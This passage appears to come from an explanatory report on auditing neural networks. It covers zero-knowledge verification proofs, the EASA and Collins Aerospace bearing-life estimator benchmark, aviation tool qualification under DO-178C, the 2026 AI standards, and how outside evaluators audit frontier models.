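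PANDA has no such guarantee. It proves that the quantised calculation is consistent, but applying that result to the original network requires an assumption that the researchers tested and did not prove. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had proved. The published measurements come from code that leaves out the zero-knowledge parts, which the researchers expect to add only a small constant factor to the proving time. The auditor learns the number and size of the layers unless the developer pads the network with dummy layers. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain that hiding the architecture is difficult because there is no short commitment to a complete network.

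The auditor can at least read the claim, because the input, ε and the inequalities on the outputs are public. Claims of this form cover only a small part of what VNN-LIB can express. For example, they can't include a condition that compares an output with an input.

### Hiding the proof of an "unsat" verdict

Bit-vector solvers and case-splitting verifiers produce a different kind of evidence. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) introduced ZKUNSAT, which shows, without revealing the proof, that a formula over true/false variables has no solution. Each step of such a proof combines two clauses. For example, "a or b" and "not b or c" give "a or c". ZKUNSAT turns every clause into a polynomial, so each step becomes an equation between hidden polynomials.

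Keeping the proof private does not keep the weights secret when the formula is public, because a formula that encodes a network contains its weights.

Size is also a problem. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, tested ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs from a 2002 solver competition, and it certified 220 before running out of its 32 gigabytes of memory. Their own version groups the steps into fixed-length chains, which keeps the proof's shape secret and avoids storing most intermediate clauses. It certified about 62% more proofs. But the first layer of a small digit classifier would need about 30 million clauses, and ZKUNSAT has to commit to each one.

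*ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) also hides the formula, and it accepts proofs about numbers as well as true/false variables. It is about 1,000 times as efficient as running a proof checker inside a general zero-knowledge system. It is designed for proprietary software, but it might also work for neural networks, since PICID already translates Marabou's proofs into a format for SMT solvers.

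When the formula is secret, a proof that it has no solution establishes nothing about the network by itself, because the developer could have used a contradiction such as "a and not a". The auditor also needs a proof that the formula encodes the committed network and the public query.

Marabou's own certificates may be a better starting point, because checking a leaf takes only simple arithmetic. An average ACAS Xu proof contains about 32 million numbers, even after trimming. Sable commits to about 117 billion numbers for one 4,096-token proof, so 32 million seems manageable, although exact fractions take more space than Sable's small integers. The proof would also have to hide the shape of the tree, which depends on the weights. No published system appears to do this for a neural network.

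### Joining a property proof to the deployed model

A proof that the committed weights satisfy a property does not show which weights customers get. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a company uses a biased model for its customers and switches to an unbiased one for the audit. Proofs of single runs can expose such a switch if the auditor picks real requests at random after the company has answered them. If the company used another model for 1% of requests, 300 proofs would catch it with a probability of about 95%. The auditor would have to see those customers' prompts, because the prompt is part of the statement that Sable proves.

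The robustness proof and the proof of a single run have to refer to the same commitment and the same function, which existing systems don't do. PANDA covers simple feed-forward networks with 14-bit numbers, and Sable covers language models with 8-bit weights and a different kind of commitment. Combining them for a small network looks feasible, because the proof of a single run would be much smaller than the robustness proof.

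A controller in a car or an aircraft doesn't answer requests over a network, so proofs of single runs don't suit it as well. A security chip in the device could hash the model file when it loads and sign the result, but the auditor would then have to trust the chip instead of the developer. For such a controller, the most practical arrangement today is probably for the auditor to visit once, run a verifier on the file, and record the hash that the chip should report.

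## An aviation review: the Collins Aerospace bearing-life estimator

Aircraft makers in Europe already have an outside auditor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies their designs and has the legal power to refuse one if the evidence is inadequate. From October 2021 to March 2023, EASA worked with Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, to find out whether proofs about neural networks could count as such evidence. They published their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. The neural networks they used as a test case and the queries for them are public.

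These networks estimate remaining useful life, which is how long a part will last before it needs repair or replacement. The part in the joint project is a mechanical bearing, and engineers make the same kind of estimate for hydraulic pumps and whole engines. An estimate that is too high could leave a worn bearing in service, and one that is too low wastes a good bearing. According to EASA, maintenance staff use the output on the ground, so it affects the aircraft only through their decisions.

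### Three networks, three kinds of property

The estimator reads a window of successive sensor measurements and returns one number. Collins trained three versions that differ in number of filters and input size, all built from convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU. The networks have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, according to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, the first competition report to include them. The published package, described in Kirov and Rollini (2024), *Benchmark*, contains ONNX models, VNN-LIB properties, test data and the scripts that generate the properties.

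Collins proposed three kinds of property:

- Robustness: when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate stays close to its original value.
- Monotonicity: when a bearing's measurements shift by 5% to 20% from a recorded point, the estimate moves in the expected direction.
- "If-then": when the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

A small example shows how a robustness property becomes a query. Suppose the network estimates 120 hours for a recorded window, two of the measurements are 0.5 and 0.7, and each may be off by 10%. The estimate should change by less than 10 hours. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the query would contain these lines:

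```
(assert (>= X_0 0.45))
(assert (<= X_0 0.55))
(assert (>= X_1 0.63))
(assert (<= X_1 0.77))
(assert (or (and (<= Y_0 110.0)) (and (>= Y_0 130.0))))
```

Equal lower and upper limits would fix every other input at its recorded value. The limits of 110 and 130 come from running the network once, so the query fits only that version of the model. If Collins retrained the network and its estimate for the same window became 135 hours, a verifier would report a violation of the old query even if the new network were stable. VNN-LIB 2.0 avoids this by letting an author declare the network twice, fix one copy's input at the recorded window and compare the two outputs.

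Monotonicity is harder to specify because Collins defines it around a given point, and a query that compares shifted inputs only with that point can miss a violation. Suppose the estimate is 120 hours at the recorded point, 90 hours after a 10% shift towards more wear, and 100 hours after a 20% shift. The query finds no violation because both later estimates are below 120, even though the estimate rose from 90 to 100 hours as wear increased. Comparing every pair of inputs in the range would catch this, but again requires two copies of the network.

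The if-then properties don't depend on a recorded point. An engineer who knows bearings could judge their ranges directly if someone, or a tool such as Vehicle, has translated them back from the network's rescaled inputs.

### From the operating range to test points

A maintenance engineer wants the estimate to be stable everywhere in the operating range. Kirov, Rollini, Di Guglielmo and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replace this global property with local ones around the points in a test dataset. They then apply a verifier based on abstract interpretation, which calculates a set containing every possible output, and use simulation to look for violations.

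The local proofs establish more than ordinary tests at the same points, since each covers infinitely many inputs. But a box that holds even one input fixed has no volume in the full input space, so any number of such boxes covers practically none of the operating range. The case for the whole range therefore still depends on how well the test data represent it. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work both experiments on whether the reduction is adequate and a mathematical bound on what it misses.

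In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins also presented a method that covers a complete input space. It splits the space into regions and uses a verifier to prove, for each region, that the network's error never exceeds a threshold. This suits networks that approximate a known function of a few bounded inputs. With ten slices per input, five inputs give 100,000 regions, while 200 inputs, the most that vary in any of the bearing queries, would give 10^200. The method also needs a correct answer to compare with at every point, but a bearing's true remaining life is known only if engineers have run it until it wore out.

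### The verdicts so far

The bearing benchmark has been in the competition every year since 2022. The 2026 version has 62 queries, and in the results from Ladner and colleagues, seven tools settled all of them, each proving 45 properties and finding 17 violations. The seven include nnenum, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN, which use different methods, so a shared mistake is unlikely. CORA also proved 45 properties but found none of the violations.

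A violated property may mean that the requirement is wrong rather than the network. Some of the queries allow measurements to change by 40%, and a change that large in a real bearing might well mean that its remaining life has changed too. Someone who understands bearings has to decide which is wrong for each of the 17 violations. The competition's totals don't show which kinds of property failed.

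An auditor who wanted certificates for the 45 proofs would find little available. The competition does not collect them, and the smallest Collins network is larger than any in the published experiments with APTP, the format that records only on/off splits. APTP's checker does support convolutional and ReLU layers, so the format could probably express these proofs, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

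### What the joint report concluded

ForMuLA's main positive finding is that formal methods can help show that a trained model is stable and robust and behaves as intended. EASA already had objectives for these qualities in its concept paper on machine learning, a guidance document that it revises in numbered issues. The concept paper belongs to a framework called learning assurance, which covers the evidence a developer has to produce about data, training and the resulting model. Werner, Christensen and colleagues, in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe this framework as central to EASA's planned guidelines.

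Collins Aerospace reports that the project also helped to clarify objective LM-11, which covered the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. EASA then split it into LM-11 and LM-12. The split matters for proofs because no query about one trained network can establish that the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that training again on slightly different data gives a similar network.

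EASA names scalability as the main challenge and calls for further work on models with many inputs. ForMuLA recommends no particular method or tool, so it does not endorse VNN-LIB. The partners used statistical techniques alongside proofs, for instance to assess data quality, because checking a network against a query does not show whether the training data were representative.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides by a Collins engineer, explains why aviation might want proofs despite these limits. For ordinary aircraft software, testers measure structural coverage, the share of the program's code and branches that their tests have executed. A neural network reaches full coverage after very few tests. In the two-input example network, the input (1, 0.5) turns both ReLUs on and (0, 0.5) turns both off, so two tests achieve full coverage but reveal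 almost nothing. Engineers also normally trace each line of code back to a requirement, but this fails for a neural network because nobody chose its individual weights to meet requirements.

A proof can partly fill that gap, and the analysis can also find faults. Cofer describes how engineers used Marabou to analyze a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

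The sources also use "robustness" in different ways. In the slides, Cofer uses "stability" for small changes around training points and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system is meant to handle. The competition's description of the Collins benchmark uses "robustness" for changes around a recorded point, which Kirov and Rollini call stability. An auditor who matched the benchmark's robustness queries to an aviation objective of the same name could accept evidence for the wrong objective, even if every file were well formed.

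### When a tool replaces a human check

DO-178C (2011), the main standard for airborne software, requires qualification of a software tool when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means giving the aviation authority evidence that the tool does what its user relies on it to do.

The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a faulty tool could cause. There are five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, so it needs TQL-1 for the most critical software. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so TQL-5 is enough if the applicant uses its verdict just to replace the check it automates. If the applicant also uses the verdict to skip some other activity, such as a set of tests, the verifier needs TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software.

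At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool has to do in the project and tests it against that description. At TQL-4, the authority also expects evidence from the tool's own development, which an academic group may never have recorded. DO-333, a companion standard for formal methods, also requires the applicant to justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold. SobolBox would not meet this requirement because it infers "unsat" from samples. A verifier that reasons over the real numbers would need a separate argument about rounding.

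An applicant could avoid qualifying the verifier, however complicated it is, by having a qualified checker confirm each certificate. This follows from the wording of the rule, which requires a tool to be qualified only if nobody verifies its output. The authority would still have to accept the arrangement.

The checker is easier to qualify than a verifier mainly because it is easier to test and maintain. Its small size helps only indirectly, because the evidence at TQL-5 comes from the tool's behaviour and nobody has to inspect its source code. A tester can take a valid certificate, change a multiplier or delete a leaf so that the proof no longer works, and confirm that the checker rejects it. Testing a verifier for false proofs requires networks with violations that are hard to find, and such test sets are small. Research groups also release new versions of their verifiers every year, and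 each could require another qualification, whereas the checker can stay the same.

At stricter qualification levels, the size of the tool matters directly, and a machine-checked proof like the one for the Imandra checker would be valuable evidence. But qualification may have to cover more than the checker itself. APTPchecker is small, but it relies on Gurobi for every leaf, so the qualification argument would have to include Gurobi. With Marabou's certificates, another program has to compare the starting equations with the ONNX file, and that program would also need qualification.

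DO-178C does not apply directly to the bearing estimator while it runs on the ground. It would become relevant if the estimator were used to inform pilots during flight, a use that Collins mentions. Even on the ground, operators mostly use health monitoring in addition to scheduled maintenance, and regulators have been reluctant to let a prediction replace an inspection. The estimator and the verifier raise the same question of how much evidence would justify dropping the human check.

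### The rules in 2026

Since ForMuLA, EASA has continued the work through MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine-learning applications, with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. The project examined data representativeness, generalisation and robustness. EASA lists its three test cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection for maintenance. EASA published the *MLEAP Final Report* in May 2024 to support its AI rulemaking task, RMT.0742, and the industry standard in preparation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI.

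The industry standard, now called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, comes from a joint committee of SAE, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment. Cofer's 2023 outline has four steps: training, verification of the trained model, implementation, and checks on the target hardware. A VNN-LIB proof about an ONNX file belongs to the second step. In the fourth, the developer has to show that the implementation preserves the trained model's properties, and a precise ONNX profile such as SONNX would help with this. Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, presented at a 2026 design-automation conference, still described the standard as under development.

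ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the only one of these documents devoted to formal methods for neural networks. It defines four properties (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) and covers the main kinds of method, including solvers, abstract interpretation and model checking. It gives developers and auditors a common vocabulary, although its terms differ from Cofer's, and it does not prescribe a tool or file format.

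The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this includes the system's design, its data, the testing procedures, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports. A provider could include a query, a model hash and a certificate, but the annex doesn't require them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards with more technical detail. These are voluntary, but a provider who follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. In aviation, the Act works mainly through EASA, because future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

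| Document | Status | Role of proofs | Query or certificate format |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | One possible way to meet some objectives | None prescribed |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | In preparation | One option for showing that unintended behaviour is absent, in Cofer's account | None in the public outline |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published, voluntary | Its main subject | None prescribed |
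| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Law | Not required | None prescribed |

The American regulator, the FAA, instead learns mostly from individual applications before it writes general rules. NASA (2024) has published a list of evidence for learned aircraft components that includes formal checks of properties. Neither approach requires an applicant to submit a file that the authority could run through its own verifier.

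Machine-readable queries may reach certification through commercial tools before any rule requires them. In its 2026 release, MathWorks, whose MATLAB software many aerospace engineers use, added an example that verifies all the VNN-LIB properties of the ACAS Xu networks. An engineer can therefore produce standard query files in the course of ordinary work. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), Airbus researchers who studied the stability of another predictive-maintenance network, cite ForMuLA as an example of proofs used to assess safety.

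For now, the realistic candidates are simple networks or those whose failure would do little harm. Cofer suggests that networks with a few scalar sensor inputs could support even the most critical functions, if they go through a full assurance process and their developers can justify the claim that they have no unintended behaviour. The justification could be a formal proof, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense test data. He judged in 2023 that image networks could not yet meet these objectives, and the competition's results on larger image classifiers give little reason to revise that assessment.

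### Outside audits of frontier models

Audits of the most capable general-purpose AI models use different evidence. Evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group, and the British government's AI Security Institute mainly run a model on tasks and study what it does. Their access depends on their agreement with the developer. They usually get to use the model through an interface, often before release. Some also get a version with certain safeguards switched off, the model's written reasoning, or the developer's answers to questions about training.

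None of this is a formal proof obligation, meaning a precise statement that the developer has to prove. An evaluator might report that a model completed 3 of 20 hacking tasks. That is evidence about those tasks and, with some judgement, about similar ones. A formal obligation would be hard to write because nobody has a formula for most of the harms these evaluators look for. The bearing estimator could have formal obligations because its output is one number and engineers know roughly how that number should behave.

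Tool qualification could transfer to AI evaluation more easily than proofs. Evaluators often use a second AI model to grade thousands of answers that no person reads. In aviation terms, the grader is a tool that can fail to detect an error and whose output nobody verifies. An evaluator could qualify it much as a verifier is qualified at TQL-5, by listing the faults it must detect and testing it on answers that contain them.
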